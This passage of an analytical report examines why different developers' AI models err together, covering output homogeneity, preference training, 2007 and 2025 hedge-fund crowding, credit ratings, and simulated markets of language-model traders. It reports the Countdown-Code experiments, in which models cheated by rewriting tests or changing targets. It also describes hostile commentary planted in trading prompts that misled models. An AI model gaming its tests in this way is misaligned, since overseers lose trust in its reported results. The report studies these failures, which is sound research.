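Preference optimisation could therefore make different developers' models fail together more often just by making each model more consistent, even if their tendencies to err became no more alike. Suppose two models' chances of error have a fixed correlation of 0.58. If the errors of copies of each model correlate at 0.56, as the smaller Tülu model's did before preference training, the two models' errors will correlate at about 0.33. If the copies' errors correlate at 0.80, that rises to about 0.47.

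Open-ended requests give models more room to differ than questions with two options. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 requests people had made to chatbots, and gave detailed results for 25 leading models. An embedding model turned each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

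Replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also shared phrases. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

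Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of replies, mostly to different requests, have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. They instead compared replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues had reported. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but that a real effect remains.

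However, the 61% comes from a test of how often single models repeat themselves, so the remaining effect is mainly evidence about copies of the same model. Pairs of models from different developers have average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for two different ideas. The least similar pairs are therefore about as close as two different ideas would be, and the most similar are about 0.1 closer. This comparison is rough because it compares averages with medians and the two studies used different groups of models.

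In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* reports that models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such second cluster. In replies from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Their correction makes the concentration on one idea more striking, but rivers are an old human metaphor for time too. Human replies to the same request would be needed to tell whether the models are narrower than people.

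*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models with people's first answers in published norms. It gave the models prompts such as "Name a tree" and counted exact matches, which avoids the problems of embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The models were more concentrated than people in 18 of 20 categories, and their most common answer made up 69% of answers on average, compared with 36% for people. The comparison is loose, because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

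Models from different developers therefore agree more than the question requires, at least on simple prompts. Word frequency doesn't explain which answer they give most often. In just 14 of 96 categories, the models' most frequent answer was also the word most common in general text among all the answers they gave.

Asking models for variety has a limited effect. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for more inventive answers cut the most common metaphor's share from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

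### Are newer models closer together?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that the diversity of models' outputs, as measured by embeddings, fell significantly over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared fifteen open models from five families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. They used 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style, and their results were more mixed.

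Over that period, replies from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Comparisons between different models showed significant changes on 21 measures, and replies grew less alike on 14 of them.

The count of 14 gives stock phrases the same weight as meaning. The largest rise, 169%, was on the measure of whether replies end with a formula such as an offer of further help. The measures of meaning gave conflicting results. The distance between whole-reply embeddings fell by 10%, which is consistent with Patel and colleagues, but a method that matches replies sentence by sentence showed a rise of 9.6%. The sentence method may be more reliable, because its scores correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings, on 90 pairs).

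Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling the prompts, which shows that the changes hold for these fifteen models but gives little evidence about other model families. Model sizes and architectures also varied from year to year. Parikh's one-word test found no general trend across releases after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, while several of the newest Claude models moved away. Together, these studies give good evidence that individual models repeat themselves more than they used to, but no clear evidence that different developers' models are converging.

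### Where in training models come together

Developers change many things between releases, so trends across releases can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. Qiu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing Tülu 3 with OLMo 3, another Ai2 model, at matching stages of training. Several other studies used the same Tülu model, and the apparent effect of preference optimisation depends on the measure used.

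| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation between copies of Tülu 3 8B (Begin and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Embedding distance between Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B (Qiu and colleagues) | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| Tülu 3 8B's one-word answers that match the most common answer among 105 models (Parikh) | 22% | 19% | 18% |

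Preference optimisation made Tülu more consistent and brought its answers closer in meaning to OLMo's, but moved them slightly away from the answers most models give. The equivalent OLMo model moved a little towards those answers, from 37% to 43%.

Part of the fall from 0.252 to 0.172 may again come from each model becoming more consistent. If *m* is the average embedding of a model's replies to a prompt, and all embeddings have length 1, then:

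(distance between models) − (average distance within models) = ½ |*m*₁ − *m*₂|²

The distance between the models fell by 0.080. If each model's own replies had also moved 0.080 closer together, the two models' average replies would be as far apart as before. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured similarity within both model families and found that it was already high after supervised fine-tuning and rose only modestly afterwards. This suggests that growing consistency within each model explains some but not all of the fall. However, they used a different embedding model, so their figures cannot be subtracted directly from these.

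Ai2 also designed the later training of both models, although Tülu 3 8B starts from Meta's Llama and Ai2 pretrained OLMo itself. Their preference data overlap at least in the kind of grader, since GPT-4o labelled all of Tülu's pairs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes about 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3's Instruct version, and GPT models judged some of these too. Ai2 publishes the data, so researchers could count how many prompts and pairs appear in both collections. Until someone does, the movement could come from shared pairs, similar graders, or an effect that any preference data would have. Repeating the comparison with models from two institutes and unrelated preference data would help separate these explanations.

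Much of the similarity seems to exist before preference training starts. Parikh examined four base models, which had only been pretrained. When given about six of the field's most popular answers in each category, the models ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning then produced the largest shift towards the common answers, though part of that shift came from the models learning to answer questions at all.

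Fortier and colleagues tried to change a model's favourite answers through supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including metaphors on other topics, and it then favoured "time is a river" unprompted. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share of the answers to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and 48% of the answers still used rivers. Their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies existing habits but cannot introduce new ones is too strong, because five to seven repetitions of an odd metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. A reward model also had some influence on these results, since they used Tülu's to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

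Karouzos and colleagues followed several versions of OLMo 3 from one base model through training and measured how varied their answers were. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference optimisation. The Instruct version lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in preference optimisation, though the two versions are not fully separate because its fine-tuning started from the reasoning version. How much preference optimisation narrows a model therefore depends on the data and on how narrow the model already is. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average, so training on a reward does not always narrow a model much.

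### One automatic reward, eight models

If a common reward is enough to make models behave alike, different models trained on the same flawed reward should learn to exploit it in the same way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, for example using 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. Each model received a file for its solution and a file with the test program, and could edit both. It earned the reward when the test passed, so it could cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers could determine exactly when a model had cheated by checking the arithmetic.

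Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat with reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final test. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

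Training updated only a small set of added weights in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but all the weights in the smaller ones, so comparisons between sizes are less reliable. This does not affect the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and the two large Qwen models.

The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples of cheating, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to the cheating examples in its training data. When they removed those examples and kept the reward the same, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. Whether this model cheated therefore depended more on the examples than on the reward.

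The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain the differences. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a probability proportional to:

π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β )

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of the reply and *r* is the reply's reward. Suppose two models cannot solve a problem honestly, the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that initially cheats once in 100 attempts ends up cheating 99.6% of the time, while one that initially cheats once in a million attempts ends up cheating about 2% of the time, although the reward is the same.

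The second model may never discover the trick. Training in *Countdown-Code* involved about 160,000 attempts per model (4,000 problems, five passes and eight attempts each time). A model with a one-in-a-million chance of cheating on each attempt has an 85% chance of never cheating during training, and in that case the reward has no cheating to reinforce. Fine-tuning on examples of cheating raises the starting probability, and the amount needed varies. With 2,000 examples of which 5% cheated, Llama 3.2 3B went on to cheat about 80% of the time, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19%. A model family's resistance to cheating in one experiment is therefore not a fixed trait.

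The same formula implies that a shared reward model is more likely to make models alike by spreading a habit they all already have than by spreading an exploit that some of them would almost never try. Every language model already gives some wordy replies, for example. Suppose a reward model scores a wordy reply 0.5 higher than a short one, with β again at 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the wordy reply by e⁵, or about 148. A model that started with even odds ends up wordy 99% of the time, and one that started at ten to one against ends up wordy 94% of the time.

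## Financial history: traders acting on the same signals

Experiments like these cover a few models over short training runs. Finance has a longer record of firms that worked separately, learned from the same data and lost money on the same days. The best-studied cases involve hedge funds, which are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling as well as rising prices.

### August 2007

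In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer suffered record losses. Most used market-neutral strategies, buying some stocks and selling others short. To sell a stock short, a fund borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. If a fund owns $100 of one stock and is short $100 of another, and both rise by 2%, it gains $2 on the first and loses $2 on the second. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore do it little harm. The market barely moved on 7 and 8 August, yet newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

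The funds did not disclose what they held. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on thousands of US stocks. Each day, it takes a position ω in every stock *i*:

ω*ᵢ* = −(*Rᵢ* − *Rₘ*) / *N*

Here *Rᵢ* is the stock's return on the previous day and *Rₘ* is the average return of all *N* stocks. The strategy buys a stock when ω is positive and sells it short when ω is negative. If the average return was 1% yesterday, the strategy buys a stock that fell by 1% and sells short an equal amount of one that rose by 3%.

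The strategy makes money when the previous day's unusual price moves partly reverse, which they often do because a big order can briefly push a price away from its usual level. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, for instance because somebody is selling a large portfolio over several days. Khandani and Lo could therefore treat its losses as a sign of such selling.

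In 1995 the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs, but by 2007 this had fallen to 0.13%, probably in part because more funds were competing for the same profits. Funds made up for shrinking profits with leverage, which means holding positions worth more than the money they put up. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of stocks, is short another $100 million, and makes $2 million. If it put up $100 million of its own money, its leverage is 2:1 and its return is 2%, while if it put up $25 million, its leverage is 8:1 and its return is 8%. Khandani and Lo calculated that the strategy needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

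| Day in August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's loss over the first three days was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its daily returns in 2006. But over the whole week it lost only 0.43% at 2:1 leverage, which was not unusual. A fund's losses therefore depended on whether it could hold its positions until the end of the week. A fund that kept its leverage at 8:1 would have had 75% of its money left on Thursday evening and 93% on Friday evening. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have ended the week with 84%.

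### How one sale could hurt many funds

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one investor quickly closed a large market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Selling the stocks in the portfolio pushed their prices down, and buying back the stocks it was short pushed theirs up. Every fund with similar positions then lost money, even if it had not traded.

Leverage can turn such losses into further sales. A fund with $25 of its own money that owns $100 of stocks and is short another $100 has leverage of 8:1. If its positions lose $3, its own money falls to $22 and its leverage rises to about 9:1. To get back to 8:1, it has to close about $24 of its positions, and those trades push prices further against every fund that holds the same ones. Lenders may force the fund to close positions by asking for more collateral. Traders call a position crowded when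 so many funds hold it that they cannot all close it without moving the price.

Funds can end up in the same positions without copying one another. Many searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as a tendency for cheap stocks to outperform expensive ones. Many also used the same commercial risk models, from MSCI Barra and a few other suppliers. Khandani and Lo describe a thought experiment in which many funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even numbers. The rule is unrelated to the companies' value, but if one large fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money.

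The rebound on Friday is the best evidence for a hurried sale, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the companies' prospects had changed. Some of the worst losses were in mid-sized companies, which suit large computer-driven funds because the smallest stocks are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offer little profit. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default led to huge losses at bond-trading funds. Khandani and Lo think this was because fewer funds traded both bonds and stocks in 1998, and stock funds were smaller and borrowed less.

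All of this evidence is indirect, since Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions or their lenders' records. They also simulated only one strategy, which used only past prices. In a sequel with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), they examined individual trades and simulated portfolios based on five common stock-picking signals. They found signs that funds had been closing such portfolios since July. There was a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

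Khandani and Lo also concluded that some of the losses on 8 and 9 August occurred because too few traders were willing to take the other side. Some hedge funds had been acting as market makers, standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, and they probably pulled back after losing money on the two previous days. If so, overlapping positions explain only part of the damage. Khandani and Lo also could not tell whether a lender forced the first sale or several managers decided separately to reduce their risk. In 2007 they had written that some industry insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even the insiders knew all of it.

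### Later losses

Computer-driven funds lost money together again in the summer of 2025, but slowly. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they lost 4.2% between June and late July, while US stocks rose about 8%. Stocks that many investors had sold short did well and profitable companies lagged, which hurts funds that buy good companies and bet against bad ones.

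MSCI found that the most heavily shorted stocks with a second unpopular trait, such as low profitability, rose more than the separate effects of the two traits would predict. It also found that stocks with extreme values of traits such as profitability and momentum had begun to move less closely together. It considers both findings plausible signs that funds were closing crowded positions.

However, MSCI did not have the funds' holdings either, and it sells the risk models and crowding measures it used. A rally in poor-quality stocks would have hurt all these funds even if none of them had sold because of another's losses. The recovery was also weaker evidence of such selling than the one in 2007, when the simulated strategy won back most of its three-day loss in one day. This time, funds recovered about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, according to Morgan Stanley figures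 in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

The losses of autumn 2026 had a more obvious common cause. On 22 October, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index fell 2.9%. Goldman Sachs estimated that stock-picking funds lost 1.4% that day, computer-driven funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. Multi-strategy funds employ many separate teams of traders so that the teams' losses will not coincide.

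Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* attributes the funds' trouble partly to the spread of AI through the economy. One team's copper holdings do little to offset losses from another team's bet on data-centre companies if the price of copper also depends on AI. Many funds also make a team start selling once it has lost 5%, which can add to the losses. The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026) reports that the research firm PivotalPath found a high and growing overlap in the securities held by the ten largest multi-strategy funds.

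Still, a fall in technology stocks hurts everyone who owns them, even if no one has to sell. When these stocks plunged again on 5 November, hedge funds sold less than they had on six days of the previous month, so they were probably not the main cause. The episodes of 2007 and 2025 are better evidence of crowding, because movements in the overall market do little to explain the funds' losses in either case.

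### Copying and common information

Investors who buy or sell together may have copied one another or responded separately to the same news. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call the first intentional herding and the second spurious herding. An investor herds intentionally if she would have bought a stock but changes her mind when she learns that others have decided against it. Herding is spurious if, for example, interest rates rise and everyone sells stocks because bonds have become more attractive. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient.

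Copying can waste information even if every investor is rational. In a standard model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor has a private hint that is right with probability *p*. Investors decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. The first investor follows her hint. If the second makes the same choice, the third should join them whatever her own hint is, because a contrary hint would only cancel out the first choice, leaving the second as evidence in favour of joining. The fourth investor therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and faces the same choice, so she and everyone after her also join.

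If *p* is 0.55, the group settles on the wrong choice 43% of the time, hardly better than the 45% for one investor alone. If 101 investors had each voted according to their own hint, the majority would have been wrong only about 16% of the time.

Researchers who see only the trades can hardly tell whether traders copied each other or responded separately to the same information. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest removing the effect of public news and then looking for any agreement that remains. They warn that this is difficult because many things affect an investment decision and there is little data on what investors expected. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that earlier empirical studies had simply interpreted clusters of trades as herding. Researchers studying AI leaderboards have the same difficulty removing the effect of hard questions. In both fields, researchers who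 fail to account for a common cause can mistake its effect for a link between the traders or models.

In spurious herding, investors act alike because they respond separately to the same signal, much as AI systems may agree because they face the same task. Training one AI system on another's output is closer to investors copying one another. Training against a shared grader, such as a reward model, has something in common with both. Developers respond separately to a common signal, as in spurious herding, but the result is efficient only if the signal is sound. If it is not, they can all end up with the same mistake, as investors can when they copy one another.

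The losses of August 2007 also suggest that a common response to the same information can be harmful. Bikhchandani and Sharma think investors rarely copy one another's choices of individual stocks, because they cannot see those choices soon enough. The computer-driven funds probably arrived at similar positions by studying the same data, and some of the patterns they found may well have been real. The funds still lost money together when one of them had to sell.

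### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors in mortgage securities had something close to a shared grader, unlike the funds in August 2007, which shared methods but had no single institution telling them what each stock was worth. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, and the top layers lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated most of these securities and gave the top layers their highest grade, triple-A. Many investors relied on the grade instead of examining the loans, and banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

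The agencies had to estimate how many borrowers might default at once. Their models drew on decades in which US house prices had not fallen nationwide, and greatly underestimated the risk of simultaneous defaults. The theory section's model, in which each hidden score has a shared part and a private part, can also be applied to loans to show how much such an error can matter. Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer of a very large pool loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. If the loans' hidden scores correlate at 0.05, the chance of a loss is about 0.01%. If they correlate at 0.2, it is about 2.3%, roughly 200 times higher, although each loan's estimated chance of default is still 5%.

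When house prices fell nationwide, many of the ratings proved wrong at the same time. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. An investor who bought securities from ten different banks had spread the risk of any one bank choosing bad loans, but still relied on much the same estimate of how likely loans were to default together for all ten.

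Banks could also exploit the ratings, because they knew enough about the agencies' models to design a pool that only just earned the grade they wanted. They paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. This resembles using a flawed reward model to select the best of many outputs, because the securities most likely to reach investors included those that the agencies' models overrated.

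The ratings did not cause all the joint losses. A national fall in house prices would have hurt mortgage securities from every bank even if the agencies had rated them correctly, just as a hard question makes unrelated AI systems fail. More accurate ratings would mainly have changed who bought the securities, at what price and with how much borrowed money. As with benchmarks, the total loss alone is not enough to separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the risk they measured.

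### How far the parallel with AI goes

The comparison is closest for common signals. Funds found the same patterns because they searched the same data, and AI developers who train on the same preference data can produce models that favour the same kinds of responses. Funds don't have to copy or even know about each other for this to happen, and neither do developers.

The comparison between funds and AI systems also holds for hidden overlap. No fund in 2007 could see how many others held its positions, and a buyer of two AI systems usually cannot see whether their developers used the same preference data. In both cases, different company names are poor evidence of independence. For example, reward models from separate developers may all have learned from labels that GPT-4o produced.

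Diversification can disappear when people need it, even if no trading team changes its positions. Suppose the results of ten teams each consist of a shared market part with variance 1 and a private part with variance 9. Any two teams then have a correlation of 1/(1+9) = 0.1, and the ten provide as much diversification as about 5.3 independent teams. If market turbulence raises the variance of the market part to 21, the correlation becomes 21/(21+9) = 0.7, and the ten provide only as much diversification as about 1.4 independent teams.

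A low average correlation between AI systems can likewise hide a blind spot they share on one kind of question. A user who mostly asks that kind of question will get much less help from asking a second system than you would expect from the average.

The comparison is limited because trades move prices. Crowding reduces a strategy's profit, as the fall in the simulated strategy's daily return from 1.38% to 0.13% illustrates, and this gives funds a reason to look for another strategy. A benchmark score does not fall when other developers reach it. If a reward model overrates long replies, it gives the tenth developer's long replies the same bonus as the first's. A benchmark on which everyone scores 98% does become less useful for advertising, but that would happen whether its answer key was right or wrong.

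Leaderboards based on votes between two replies are a partial exception. If voters like heavy formatting, a model's advantage from using it disappears once every rival does the same, as it does in a crowded trade. But a fund can leave a crowded trade that no longer pays and lose little, whereas a developer who gave up the formatting alone would lose votes, so no developer has a reason to stop.

In August 2007, one fund's trades could cause losses at another, and those losses could force more trades. Joint failures on a benchmark don't spread this way, because they come from weaknesses the AI systems already had. One system's wrong answer doesn't make others more likely to miss the same question unless they see that answer or act in the same market, as language models that trade with one another do.

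Markets also limit how many traders can act alike, and correct the resulting errors, in ways that benchmarks do not. Every buyer of a stock needs a seller, so the whole market cannot buy at once, whereas every AI system can give the same wrong answer. When forced sales push a price too low, other traders can profit by buying, which probably helps explain why most of the loss in August 2007 reversed within a day. People who find an error in a benchmark's answer key have no comparably direct way to profit from it.

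Credit ratings are a closer match for benchmarks and reward models than stock prices are, because a rating did not fall when more investors relied on it. The agencies' error lasted for years while the securities spread. It came to light when borrowers stopped paying, which was evidence from outside the rating system. A flawed benchmark may go uncorrected for longer, because a model's wrong answers are scattered among many users, who may not notice or report them.

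## Simulated markets with language-model traders

People outside a trading firm can rarely tell which AI model, if any, is behind an order. Researchers have therefore built artificial markets in which they choose the traders and know what the asset is worth. Unlike benchmarks, these markets also show how the models' trades move prices.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models in experimental markets used less varied strategies than people, relied more on the asset's underlying value, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. If all traders rely on an asset's underlying value, its price should stay accurate as long as they estimate that value correctly.

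### Do different models trade alike?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between the asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers ran each model five times on every scenario and averaged the answers.

Sensible traders will all buy when the price is well below the value, so agreement of that kind is no cause for concern. To remove it, Ross and colleagues split each model's trade *a* into two parts:

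*a* = λ × (value − price) + *r*

Here λ is how much the model usually trades per dollar of mispricing, and *r* is the difference between its actual trade and the trade λ predicts. If a model usually buys 1.5 shares for every dollar the price is below the value, it should buy 30 shares when the price is $20 below. If it buys 36, *r* is 6.

The values of *r* were correlated across models. For a single model, *r* had a variance of 0.021. Ross and colleagues estimate that the variance of the average *r* cannot fall below 0.010, however many such models trade. This "risk floor" is the term ρσ² in the formula for averaging correlated errors, where ρ is the average correlation between models and σ² is the variance for a single model. It implies an average correlation of 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48, so averaging any number of these models would reduce the variance no more than averaging 2.1 independent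 ones. Ross and colleagues checked the floor by drawing random groups from the same set of models, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test how other models would behave.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro and, separately, by ratings from Chatbot Arena. With both measures, a pair's average capability strongly predicted its correlation (*p* = 0.001 or less), while having the same developer made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

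That conclusion is based on very little data. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the *p*-values are probably too small. One unusual model could produce much of the trend. The paper's models include Llama 3.2 3B, whose Chatbot Arena rating is far below the rest. If it traded erratically, its six pairs would combine low capability with low correlation. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and check how often a trend this strong appears by chance.

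The evidence on developers is even thinner. The paper describes a panel of seven models but lists eight, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whichever one was left out, only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find an effect of sharing a company. They also found an effect of accuracy, which makes the trend with capability more believable than it would be from seven models alone.

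The correlation of 0.48 could arise without similar training. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so *r* still includes each model's responses to price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Suppose two unrelated models both buy more when analysts are optimistic, and this accounts for half the variance of *r* in each. Their values of *r* will then correlate at 0.5, close to the measured 0.48. Hard questions on a benchmark have the same effect as the analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that *r* can include well-reasoned responses. They could measure how much of the correlation these responses explain by also removing the effects of trends, volatility and opinions.

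A higher correlation doesn't always mean a higher floor, because the floor also depends on the variance of *r*. If more capable models had a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.4, but a variance of 0.015 instead of 0.030, their floor would be 0.009 instead of 0.012. Ross and colleagues give one floor for the whole panel, so we can't tell from their figures whether the floor rises with capability.

They do not identify the mechanism. One possibility they mention is that capable models trained on overlapping data learn to notice the same features. Another is that training on human preferences pushes different developers' models towards the same responses, which would be an effect of shared measurement. Researchers could test this by running the same 64 scenarios on versions of a model saved before and after preference training, as Begin and colleagues did in their prediction market.

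### When the traders have good information

Ross and colleagues then simulated markets for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Some of the traders were copies of one language model. Each copy received recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the asset's value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order per trader.

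As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely. Ross and colleagues found this with all three models they tried, each in its own market with five random seeds per setting. Agreement helped here because the traders agreed on something true. When the value jumped to $120, they all bought, and the price rose quickly.

In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. The error was larger with models that responded less strongly to mispricing. Gemini traded about 1.51 units per dollar of mispricing, Haiku 1.25 and Sonnet 1.15. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but a cautious trader will take longer to correct a price.

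### When every trader gets the same false commentary

In another set of markets, Ross and colleagues added eight pieces of commentary to every trader's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the hostile version, all eight said that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one.

With neutral commentary, prices followed the value better than in a market of random traders, although volatility rose with the share of language models. With hostile commentary, the pricing error grew as language models replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times the random-trader error in markets made up entirely of language models. All orders moved the price towards the value under neutral commentary, but under hostile commentary the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and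 42% for Sonnet.

The experiment mainly shows that these models act on false information when prompted to, although Ross and colleagues describe this result as the same correlated behaviour becoming a liability. If the estimate is $100 and a trader accepts that it is 25% to 30% too high, the trader will value the asset at $77 to $80. One trader with that belief would push the price there just as a hundred would, because the price in this simulation depends on the average order. The error grew with the share of language models because misled traders were replacing random ones, which would happen even if the models shared nothing except the commentary.

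Each market also contained only one family of language models, so the experiments did not test what happens when different developers' models trade together. Ross and colleagues note in an appendix that shared commentary should cause correlated errors whatever the mix of families. The experiments used three seeds per setting.

Two more comparisons would help separate the causes. Researchers could tell half the traders that the estimate is too high and the other half that it is too low. If the pricing error then mostly disappeared, the shared commentary would have caused it. They could also keep the hostile commentary and mix the three families in one market. If the mixed market did no better than markets with one family, similar training within a family would not be the main problem.

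Sonnet's poor result may still reflect how it was trained. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that does so more reliably may be easier to mislead with an instruction hidden in market commentary. If preference training strengthens this tendency in every developer's models, it could make them all vulnerable to the same false message. The experiment included only three models and no versions from before preference training, so this remains a guess.

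### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Traders who agree can move a price only if they trade enough of the asset at about the same time. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimated how many AI agents that would take. They asked one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline reported an investigation into the company's accounts. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time and the OpenAI model sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

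Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading with agents that made the same choices with the same probabilities. The headline was false, and the shares were worth $100 throughout. They counted a fall to at least 5% below that value as a crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The other two models gave similar results.

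These numbers depend on several assumptions. Each agent holds 300 shares, sells them in one order and makes a decision every 240 seconds, so all the sales arrive within four minutes. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents. Other traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar by which the stock is underpriced.

A rough calculation explains the threshold. If 14 out of every 15 agents sell 300 shares each over 240 seconds, 200 agents sell about 233 shares per second, and the price has to fall by about $2.90 before the other traders buy shares that quickly. The rest of the fall comes from the assumption that each sale can move the price by as much as five times the usual amount when the market is volatile. Without this assumption, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did, because they sell about 467 shares per second, which by the same calculation requires a fall of about $5.80.

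| Setting | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, DeepSeek agents | 92% | 100% |
| Agents from all three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, such as day trader or retiree | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
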